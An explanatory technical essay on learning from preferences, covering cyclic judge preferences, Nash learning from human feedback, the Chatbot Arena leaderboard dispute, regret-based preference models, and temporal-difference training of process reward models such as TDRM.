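### Cycles in games and judgments

Games can also produce cycles, which a single score per item can't represent. Cycles occur in rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, and in more complicated games. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) cites research on real games which found that cycles are most common among middling strategies and rarer among very weak and very strong ones. A result against one opponent is therefore an unreliable measure of strength, and the developers of leading programs for StarCraft and Dota 2 trained and tested them against many opponents.

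These are cycles among players. Positions can't form a cycle if the score of each is a given player's chance of beating a given opponent from there, because single numbers can always be ranked.

Even a careful judge's preferences between answers can form a cycle. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen when the judge chooses whichever item is better on two features out of three. Suppose the features are accuracy, clarity and brevity. Answer A is the most accurate and the least brief, B is the clearest and the least accurate, and C is the briefest and the least clear. B then beats A on clarity and brevity, C beats B on accuracy and brevity, and A beats C on accuracy and clarity.

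A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle when no member's own preferences do, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three answers A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds of all annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Xu's team measured how often language-model judges produce cycles. The judge compared three chatbots' answers to the same instruction in pairs, and the team averaged the results over both orders of each pair. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, about 4% of instructions produced a cycle when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality, and about 8% did when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21% to 23% for every set of chatbots.

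A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles therefore probably come from random choices and a bias towards one position in the prompt, rather than from stable but circular preferences. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the model could not tell the answers apart. Both judges are old, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

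The cycles disappeared when Xu's team averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. No three of the 20 chatbots formed a loop in which each beat the next. But the ranking still depended on which chatbot all the others were compared against. Comparing every pair of chatbots and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

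### Learning the comparison instead of a score

If preferences can form cycles, one option is to give up scores and learn the comparison directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Without scores, there is no highest-scoring answer to aim for, so they look for a policy that no other policy beats:

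$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that an answer from π is preferred to an answer from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write an answer and the preference model picks the winner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time.

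Suppose the first of the three groups of annotators now makes up 30% of the total and the other two 35% each. Then 65% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If every pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives C the highest score. A policy that only maximises reward then always answers C, although 65% of annotators prefer B to C. The equilibrium policy answers A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%, and every rival policy wins half of its comparisons against it. A small change in the size of the groups could make the reward-maximising policy switch entirely to another answer, but would barely change the equilibrium.

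Munos's team use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium better reflects diverse preferences. The equilibrium covers all three answers, but in this example users get their favourite answer about a third of the time under either policy. To do better, the policy would have to know which group a user belongs to.

Munos and colleagues point out that maximising reward can differ from maximising the chance of winning even when there are no cycles and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1, while another's score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the average score but loses about 58% of comparisons with the first. Which policy is better depends on whether an occasional excellent answer is worth several slightly worse ones.

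Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model depends less on which answers were compared. When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, an answer's score depends on the answers it was compared with. In the example with three groups, A would get a higher score if annotators mostly compared it with B than if they mostly compared it with C. A preference model doesn't have to combine the two results into one number. But a real network still has to generalise to unfamiliar pairs, so its predictions depend partly on its training data.

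Comparing answers directly takes more computation than scoring them separately. A reward model can rank 16 answers by scoring each one once, while a preference model has to evaluate 120 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a preference model's prediction can change when the two answers swap places in the input.

Their alternative is to give each answer a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, the list represents a direction on a circle, given by an angle θ, and the chance that answer i beats answer j is

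$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\lambda\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)\big)$$

where λ sets how strong the preferences are. With λ = 1 and three answers at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each beats the next 70% of the time, and the last beats the first. Longer lists can represent any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of answers. The language model still processes each answer only once, and comparing two lists takes very little time.

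This model was almost perfectly accurate on data that Zhang's team built to contain cycles, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The advantage on ordinary data is much less clear. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model on the same preference data and evaluated them on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers. Among the versions built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10%, the best version of Zhang's model scored 70.08%, and a hybrid that adds an ordinary score to the circular part scored 70.95%.

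The hybrid's lead of 0.85 points is small compared with the effect of minor design choices. Removing the rule that fixes the length of its lists lowered the score by 0.97 points in one version and raised it by 0.58 in another. Starting from a smaller model, the hybrid led the Bradley–Terry version by 1.7 points, which is somewhat better evidence. Another test used sets of four answers in which one beat the other three and those three formed a cycle. The hybrid learned faster than Zhang's model and ended up more accurate, but the cycles were again artificial. Modelling cycles clearly helps when the data contain many of them, but these experiments don't show that ordinary preference data do.

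Finding an equilibrium is also harder when a policy has to act over many steps. A standard method treats every rule of behaviour, with one action for each state, as a separate move in the game. With 10 states and 4 actions per state, there are about a million such rules. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a linear program with 51 variables can solve a problem of this size, provided the preferences compare individual states and actions and the environment meets certain conditions. This removes much of the extra computation in small, fully known environments. Language models have far too many states for exact methods. For large problems, the team offer an approximate algorithm, which they tested on 13 tasks.

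### Chatbot arenas

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, holds many contests between language models, as a chess league does between players, but a visitor decides each one by opinion.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from about 2 million of these contests and argued that the site's policies favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper's main complaint was that some companies could test many unreleased versions of their models at once and publish only the best result. The team counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. The conference version of the paper gives the same number but attributes it to "one provider".

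Every rating includes some luck, so the best of several ratings tends to be too high. To show this, Singh's team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from such chance differences. LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be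 rated about 14 points too high.

Singh's team reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulated versions also differed in true quality, by an amount that LMArena calls arbitrary, so part of the gain came from finding a better model and would not fade with more votes. LMArena considers that a benefit of testing, but it is still an unfair advantage if only some companies know they can test several versions. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many versions as the site has room for. Singh's team found no private models from academic laboratories.

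LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of the data that goes to open models, and said the true share was 40.9%. Singh's paper gives 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models. It gives another 29.7% for models whose weights are public, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number. Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of the data.

Access to the data matters because companies can train on it. When Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this doesn't show a similar gain in human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve much on Arena-style questions. Singh's team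 saw limited benefits on other tasks.

They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model's rating depends on old opponents and old questions, which makes it harder to compare with newer models. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that when a company tests more than 10 versions in parallel, the released model's rating will be "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. New votes are a good way to correct a rating inflated by luck, since they don't depend on the luck that got the version selected. LMArena did not accept the proposal to publish every private result.

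More votes can't correct a preference that the voters share. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters chose an answer with a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. If there were no ties, random choices would disagree with about 50% of votes, so the figure implies that the votes were almost unrelated to quality as Surge AI judges it. Surge AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the result would mean little if it picked votes that already looked doubtful. Stiennon's trained labellers agreed with the researchers far more often, but they were comparing short summaries of a post they had just read. Arena's visitors can ask about anything, including subjects they don't know well enough to tell whether a convincing answer is correct.

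## What reward does a preference between two sequences reveal?

When annotators compare two answers to a prompt, each label applies to a complete answer. A clip of a robot or a stretch of a game contains many actions, and a preference between two of these sequences doesn't show which actions mattered. A policy chooses actions one at a time, so the reward model must score every step.

### Adding up the steps

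The usual solution is to add up the step rewards in each segment, as Christiano's team did with their clips. Researchers call this sum the partial return, because it covers only part of an episode. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to the sums for segments A and B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Suppose that in one clip a kitchen robot picks up a cup and puts it on a shelf, and in another it stands still for two steps. Annotators prefer the first clip 3 times out of 4, so the sums must differ by 1.10. If standing still scores 0, all of these rewards fit the labels equally well:

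| Picking up the cup | Shelving it | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2.10 | −1.00 | 1.10 |

A policy trained on the rewards in the last row would learn to pick up cups and never shelve them. Comparisons between other clips can help determine each step's reward. Suppose one clip shows a robot picking up a cup and then standing still, and another shows it only standing still. If annotators split evenly between them, picking up must be worth 0 and shelving 1.10. But if two steps always occur together, no set of labels can determine their separate rewards.

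If the two clips in a pair always have the same length, even unlimited labels can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. The scores of answers to a prompt have the same ambiguity, which is harmless there, but adding a constant to the reward for every step can reverse the task. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. If every step's reward is raised by 2, the robot gains 1 point per step and should never arrive. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this problem is partly why researchers often force every episode to last equally long.

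### What the sum leaves out

Their main objection is that people judge a clip by more than the rewards inside it. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, but the crash isn't counted in the first, so the clip of the car about to hit the wall has the higher partial return. Most viewers would probably prefer the escape, because they also consider where each clip starts and ends.

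The problem is worse when the reward stays constant until the end, as in chess. Any two clips of equal length from the middle of a game have equal partial returns, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, even if a player gives away a queen in one of them.

Partial return can also favor a bad decision that turned out well. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1% chance of paying $100. Buying it loses $1 on average. But a clip of someone buying a winning ticket has a partial return of 98, compared with 0 for a clip of someone keeping their money.

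### Measuring decisions by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare segments by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. Let V\*(s) be the value of state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t \in A}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

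The best action in a state has zero regret, and any other has positive regret. Buying the lottery ticket has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses, so the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the clip of the person who keeps their money.

If actions have certain outcomes, the values of the states in the middle cancel:

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{t \in A} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

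Regret corrects partial return for the start and end states. Suppose two robots lose 1 point per step, and one takes two steps towards its goal while the other takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2. But the second robot is now two steps further from the goal instead of two steps closer, so its regret is 4, while the first robot's is 0. The regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the robot that approaches the goal, and the partial return model predicts 50%.

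Preferences based on regret can also identify rewards that preferences based on partial return can't. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins some amount half the time and otherwise loses 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. People who always chose the larger partial return would rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their labels would be the same for both prizes. If they sometimes chose the smaller one, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their error rate would depend on the prize. But they would prefer safety to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons with a prize of 9 and once in 60,000 with a prize of 11, so detecting the difference would take an enormous number of labels. Under the regret model, 62% of people prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and 38% when it is 9, whether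 the clip shows a win or a loss.

Knox's team prove that unlimited labels always identify the set of best policies if they are generated by regret, but not always if they are generated by partial return. The proof doesn't show whether people judge by regret, and many would surely hesitate to prefer a clip in which someone loses 10 points on a good bet.

### What people's choices look like

To find out, the team recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Most moves subtracted 1 or 2 points, coins added 1, reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. The subjects first learned these rules, with points presented as money, and drove the van themselves. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs. After removing people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, the team had 1,812 preferences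 from 50 people.

Since the researchers knew the true rewards, they could check how well each formula predicted the choices. The average loss on held-out labels was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the recorded choice. Regret is better, but neither model predicts individual choices well, partly because subjects could call two clips equal, and no model of this kind can score better than a guess on those pairs. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, which directly supports the objection about start and end states.

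The van always moved as directed, so these data don't test the objection about luck. A formula that counts the change in expected return, whether or not luck caused it, would fit them exactly as well as regret does.

The team then hid the true rewards and tried to recover them from the labels. When they divided the data into sets of about 18 to 91 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With about 181 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The data favored the partial return model, because the researchers had collected some of it solely to help that model. Without that part of the data, the partial return model did worse than a van that moved at random.

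Another experiment used 100 similar generated tasks and gave each model labels that followed its own assumptions perfectly. The regret model still led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every amount of data tested, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on describing people's preferences better.

Regret is harder to compute, because V\* depends on the reward the program is learning, and each change to that reward can change the best policy. Knox's team prepared a set of policies in advance and recorded how many coins, roadblocks and other features each would encounter from every state. For any candidate reward, they could then estimate V\* from the policies that scored best. This is practical on a small grid when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the team left deep networks to later work.

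The instructions also affect how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some subjects each clip's partial return and others its regret, without telling them to use the number. Both groups' choices moved towards the number they saw. Teaching people to calculate either quantity also moved their choices towards it, with ten subjects in each group. But when the team taught people on the delivery task and then tested them on a spaceship game, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules was too tiring.

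Closer agreement with a preference model didn't always produce a better reward. People trained to use partial return followed it more closely, yet the rewards learned from their labels led to comparatively poor policies. A developer who trains people to label by partial return may therefore get the intended labels but a less informative dataset.

### Judges who misunderstand the world

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action. In chess, that would require knowing the result of perfect play from every position. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people often want help from AI because they don't know the best action.

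Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure on its right, and a person wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A program that has the true layout and models the person as knowing it will infer that there must be a reward on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus the value that the person expects from the final state:

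$$\sum_{t \in A} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

The program learns r and V together from the labels, and V doesn't have to be correct. If a person prefers clips that capture a queen, V can account for this as a belief that captures lead to winning, while r rewards only the win. With partial return, the program can account for the preference only through the reward, so it may learn to value captures for their own sake.

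Their analysis gives these answers to whether a program with unlimited labels would recover the person's real goal:

| How the person chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct |
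| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The result in the middle row also depends on the program having an accurate model of the environment. The tasks in this analysis never end, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which behavior is best, unlike in the tasks that Knox's team studied.

Bootstrapped return looks like the safest assumption in this table, but learning two functions takes more data. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two artificial judges, one of whom believed that the robot could pass through walls. They needed about 15,000 choices, or 600 per square, to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range. Pairs of clips that ended in the same state made learning faster, because V then cancels. The simulated judges followed the formula exactly, so the experiment doesn't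 test whether people do. *SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret, and assumes only that the judge understands what happens under the policy being evaluated.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Programs trained with the partial return model often work well, even though the model may describe people badly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible explanation. The optimal advantage of an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. A segment's regret is the negative sum of its advantages. The partial return and regret models therefore both add up one number per step and put the sums through the logistic function. If people judge by regret, a network fitted under the partial return model learns approximate advantages, even if the programmer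 calls them rewards.

Using exact advantages as rewards doesn't change which policy is optimal. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less. Always choosing the best action therefore gives a return of 0, the highest possible from any state. Learning can also be faster, because each action's reward immediately reflects its long-term effect. Knox and colleagues confirmed this in simulations on 100 small tasks.

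Learned advantages have errors. Comparisons between equal-length clips can't detect a constant added to every estimate, and this constant matters again when the estimates are used as rewards. For the robot that loses 1 point per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If the network's estimates are all 1.1 too high, they fit the labels equally well, but a step towards the goal scores 1.1 and a step away scores −0.9. Going away and back then earns 0.2, so a policy that maximises total reward will repeat this loop forever. If the programmer instead treated the scores as advantages and picked the highest-scoring action in each state, the robot would go straight to the goal.

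The opposite error is harmful when the task is to keep going. Suppose a robot should balance a pole for as long as possible, and every reward estimate is 1 too low. The robot now loses 1 point per step while balancing, and dropping the pole ends the episode and stops the loss, so the robot drops it.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation with labels generated from regret. They compared using the learned scores as rewards with using them as advantages in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best available loop's total correctly predicted the direction of the difference. In the other two, both policies were nearly optimal. The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these tasks, but when it mattered, it biased the policy towards or against finishing.

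One remedy is to continue clips past the end of an episode with a reward of 0 for every later step, which gives the scores a fixed zero point. In tests on 30 tasks, this brought the best action's score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Subtracting the best action's score in every state would complete the correction if people judge by regret. But if they judge by partial return, it could erase real differences between good and bad states, and the researchers advise against it.

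A learned advantage also goes out of date when the environment changes. If someone locks a door on the robot's route, walking towards that door is no longer the best action, but its learned advantage is still 0. A true reward of −1 per step would still be correct, and the robot could use it to find another route.

Developers usually train language models to give the answer with the highest score, without considering later turns in the conversation. This is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes the answer's expected effect on those turns. It is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since an answer that pleases now may make the rest of the conversation worse. But the advantage interpretation requires annotators to anticipate later turns when they compare answers, and Knox and colleagues report no experiment on whether they do. The training code is the same under both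 interpretations, so we can't tell from its success which is right.

### Spreading credit over the steps

These arguments concern what a preference label means. Other researchers still assume that a sequence's score is the sum of its step scores, and look for better ways to divide credit among the steps.

Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, give every recorded episode an Elo rating, like those used for chess players. An episode that beats another gains Elo points, and the program divides the gain equally among the episode's steps. A gain of 16 points in a 1,000-step episode adds 0.016 to the score of each step. The usual partial return loss also pushes up the reward for every step of the winning segment by the same amount. In both methods, good and bad steps get different rewards only because they appear in different winning and losing episodes and because the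 network generalises.

Ju's team tested the method on four Atari games with episodes of up to 5,000 steps. Scripts that read the game's score supplied the preferences. In Pong, for instance, the script ranked games by final margin and, between equally bad losses, ranked the longer game higher. The team says in one place that the method is consistently better than existing ones and in another that it is only comparable. The paper gives learning curves but no final scores. Changing the Pong script greatly changed what the program learned, and some scripts did not produce a useful player.

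*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues) uses the environment's dynamics to narrow down the possible rewards. A network first learns to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action. This training needs no labels, so it can use everything the robot does. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features the network has learned, so actions with similar consequences tend to get similar rewards.

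They added this to PEBBLE, an existing method for learning from preferences, and tested two ways of training the prediction, called distillation and contrastive learning. The scores below are averages over ten runs, as a share of what a policy trained on the true reward earned:

| Simulated task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | With distillation, 50 labels | With contrastive learning, 50 labels |
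|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Running cheetah | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The gain with 50 labels is large in most cases. According to the paper's summary, 50 labels match the usual 500 on all three tasks, but in these results they do so only for the four-legged walker with distillation. The summary also gives 83% as the method's score on that task, while the detailed results list 0.83 for a competing method and 0.65 for the better of the two new versions. On tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, distillation often failed completely because the network learned to represent every state in the same way.

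A program generated the labels for these scores by always preferring the segment with the higher true partial return. The experiments therefore show that knowledge of the environment helps when partial return is the right model of preferences, but not how much it would help with people who also consider what is likely to happen after a segment ends.

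## What does temporal-difference training add to reward models for language models?

When a long solution to a mathematics problem gets a single grade, it raises the same credit assignment problem as a chess game. Several teams have recently tried TD learning or related methods on reward models that score reasoning. Most of them train on whether answers are correct, not on preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* that developers of reward models for mathematics skip pairwise comparisons because they know the right answers. This work therefore resembles learning from game outcomes more than learning from people's votes.

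### Three ways to label a step

An outcome reward model, which scores a complete answer, is formally a special case of a process reward model, which scores each step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model as a function that divides an answer into pieces and assigns a number to each, so an outcome model is one that leaves the answer in one piece. In practice, a program can produce labels for an outcome model just by comparing the final answer with the known one, while a process model needs a label for every step.

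People can supply these labels by reading solutions and marking each step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hunter Lightman's team in which a process model trained on such marks picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems. The figure was 72.4% for an outcome model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The marks are expensive because the annotators have to follow the mathematics.

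A cheaper method, which a system called Math-Shepherd introduced, has a language model finish the solution several times from the end of the step. The soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does, and 0 otherwise. Both labels estimate a value instead of judging the step itself. A correct step in a hard problem gets a low soft label if the model usually fails from there, and a wrong step gets a high one if the model usually notices the error and repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that correcting noisy labels of this kind raised the average F1 score by up to 27 points. (F1 is high only if a model catches wrong steps without flagging many right ones.)

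Sources disagree about how good the automatic labels are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that Math-Shepherd's automatic labels can outperform human ones, while *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites comparisons in which automatic labels do worse than labels from people or model judges. Producing automatic labels also takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations for each of about 1.5 million steps, or about 24 million in total.

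TD learning avoids the extra continuations by using the model's own score for a later step as the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of the rule, in which the target also includes any reward received between the two steps. In chess, that reward is zero until the game ends. As in games, errors in the later scores carry over into the targets.

### If the labels were preferences

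When a program can check answers, every finished solution has a known value of 1 or 0, and the score of a half-finished one is the chance that it will end up right. A preference between two answers is evidence only about the difference between their scores, but TD training needs a value for each finished answer.

A developer could get the final value by first fitting a reward model to the preferences, then training a value function on its scores, as Stiennon's team did for summaries. But the reward model's mistakes would then spread to the value of every earlier step. If it overrated long answers, the value function would overrate any opening that tends to lead to one. The final value could also be an answer's win rate against other answers to the same prompt, though this would depend on which answers it was compared with. Each sampled continuation would also need to be judged.

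Using a pairwise loss is a much smaller change. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled solutions from a language model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one for each problem. It trained one reward model with DPO's pairwise loss and another to predict whether each solution was correct. The pairwise model's F1 score for finding wrong steps was 2.4 points higher on the smallest of four language models, and the two scores were within 2 points of each other on the rest. The form of the loss therefore mattered little here, but this may not hold for human preferences, which are much noisier than the answer checker's labels used in these experiments.

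### How TDRM builds its targets

The most direct attempt to train a process reward model with TD is TDRM, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*. It starts from solutions whose steps already have correct-or-incorrect labels, so TD supplements the step labels instead of replacing them. The team's ordinary process model learns the same labels directly. TDRM gives step t a target made up of the rewards for n steps, discounted by γ, and the model's own score V for the step that follows them:

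$$v_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V_{t+n}$$

The reward r for each step depends on its label and its length l, compared with the longest step's length L:

$$r = r_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi l}{L}\right)$$

The reward varies with step length to keep the length of the reasoning stable. With the paper's constants, a correct step earns between 1 and 2 and an incorrect one between −10 and 0. The paper's text and formula are inconsistent about whether short steps earn the high or low end of each range.

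The program then clamps the target, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The clamped target ṽ serves as a soft label in the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell = -\tilde v_t\log p_t - (1-\tilde v_t)\log(1-p_t)$$

where p is the model's score for the step. The loss is lowest when p equals ṽ.

Clamping makes one-step TDRM, as printed, almost identical to the ordinary process model. Suppose a step is correct, the model scores the next one at 0.3, and γ is 0.8. The reward is at least 1, so the target is at least 1.24, which the program lowers to 1. Every correct step gets a target of 1, whatever comes next, because V can't be negative. For an incorrect step, the target stays above 0 only if the reward is higher than −0.8, which is true for less than a fifth of the range of lengths.

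With a two-step lookahead, the model learns to give a low score to a correct step that comes just before a mistake. For example, if a correct step earns 1.5 and the next step is wrong and earns −5, the rewards sum to 1.5 − 0.8 × 5 = −2.5. The value term can add at most 0.64, so the target becomes 0.

The program may not have used these constants. On the project's web page, Zhang and colleagues update a step's value to 0.4999 + 0.8 × 0.4997 = 0.8997, where the first number is the step's old value instead of a reward of at least 1. The two descriptions can't both be right. The team's released code should show what the program did.

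### Eleven problems out of 500

To test the reward models, the TDRM team had each one choose among solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A version of Mistral 7B trained on mathematics had written 1,024 solutions to each. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was right, for reward models built on two different language models:

| Reward models built on | Solutions per problem | Outcome | Ordinary process | TDRM |
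|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 45.6 |

The gain of up to 6.6% reported in the paper's summary is the relative improvement from the outcome model's 54.8 to TDRM's 58.4. The ordinary process model is the fairer baseline, since it differs from TDRM only in its targets. TDRM's largest lead over that model is 2.2 points, or 11 problems, which is about the standard error of a single score. With Llama and 128 samples, TDRM scores 1.2 points lower than the process model.

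The standard error of one score is a crude guide because both reward models choose from the same solutions and will often succeed or fail on the same problems. A better test uses only the problems that one model got right and the other got wrong. A lead of 11 would be significant at the usual 5% level if there were 31 or fewer of these problems, but the team doesn't report how many there were.

It is also unclear which version of TDRM scored 58.4. A caption lists this as the score of the three-step version, which the team used for reinforcement learning. But a comparison of look-ahead lengths lists 58.4 for the one-step version, 56.2 for two steps and 56.8 for three. If that comparison is right, the three-step version beat the ordinary process model by three problems and the two-step version only tied with it. With 128 samples, two steps did best. This irregular pattern looks like noise,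 and reporting the best of three versions on the test problems makes the method look better than it is. The one-step version, which scored 58.4 in that comparison, also has printed targets that hardly differ from ordinary labels.

TDRM scored 73.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 71.3% for the ordinary process model. The difference is about 25 of 1,319 problems, or one and a half standard errors of a single score.

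The paper also claims a gain of up to 23.7% in tree search, where the reward model has to judge unfinished solutions. This gain is over an outcome model, which was trained only on finished solutions. The comparison shows that a process model suits this task better, but it provides little evidence about the effect of TD.

The team also argues that TDRM's scores are smoother. By its measure of how much scores change between neighbouring steps, TDRM averages 0.274 and the ordinary process model averages 0.333. Multiplying all of the ordinary model's scores by 0.82 would reduce its average to about the same level without changing any choice in best-of-N. Smoothness isn't obviously good either, because a useful score should drop sharply when a solution goes wrong.

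### TDRM as a training reward

For reinforcement learning, the team combines the process model's score with an automatic check of the final answer:

$$r_{\text{final}} = 0.2\,r_{\text{process}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{check}}$$

The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several solutions to each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives every token in the solution the same credit. The published algorithm uses the process model's score only near the end of each solution. TDRM therefore works as an outcome reward model at this stage, and the policy's updates don't reflect which steps scored well.

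The process model's extra score can still help when every solution in the group is wrong. The check gives all of these solutions 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the check alone, but the process model's scores still differ. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences to the same size, however small the process model's weight. This helps only if the process model scores promising wrong solutions higher than hopeless ones.

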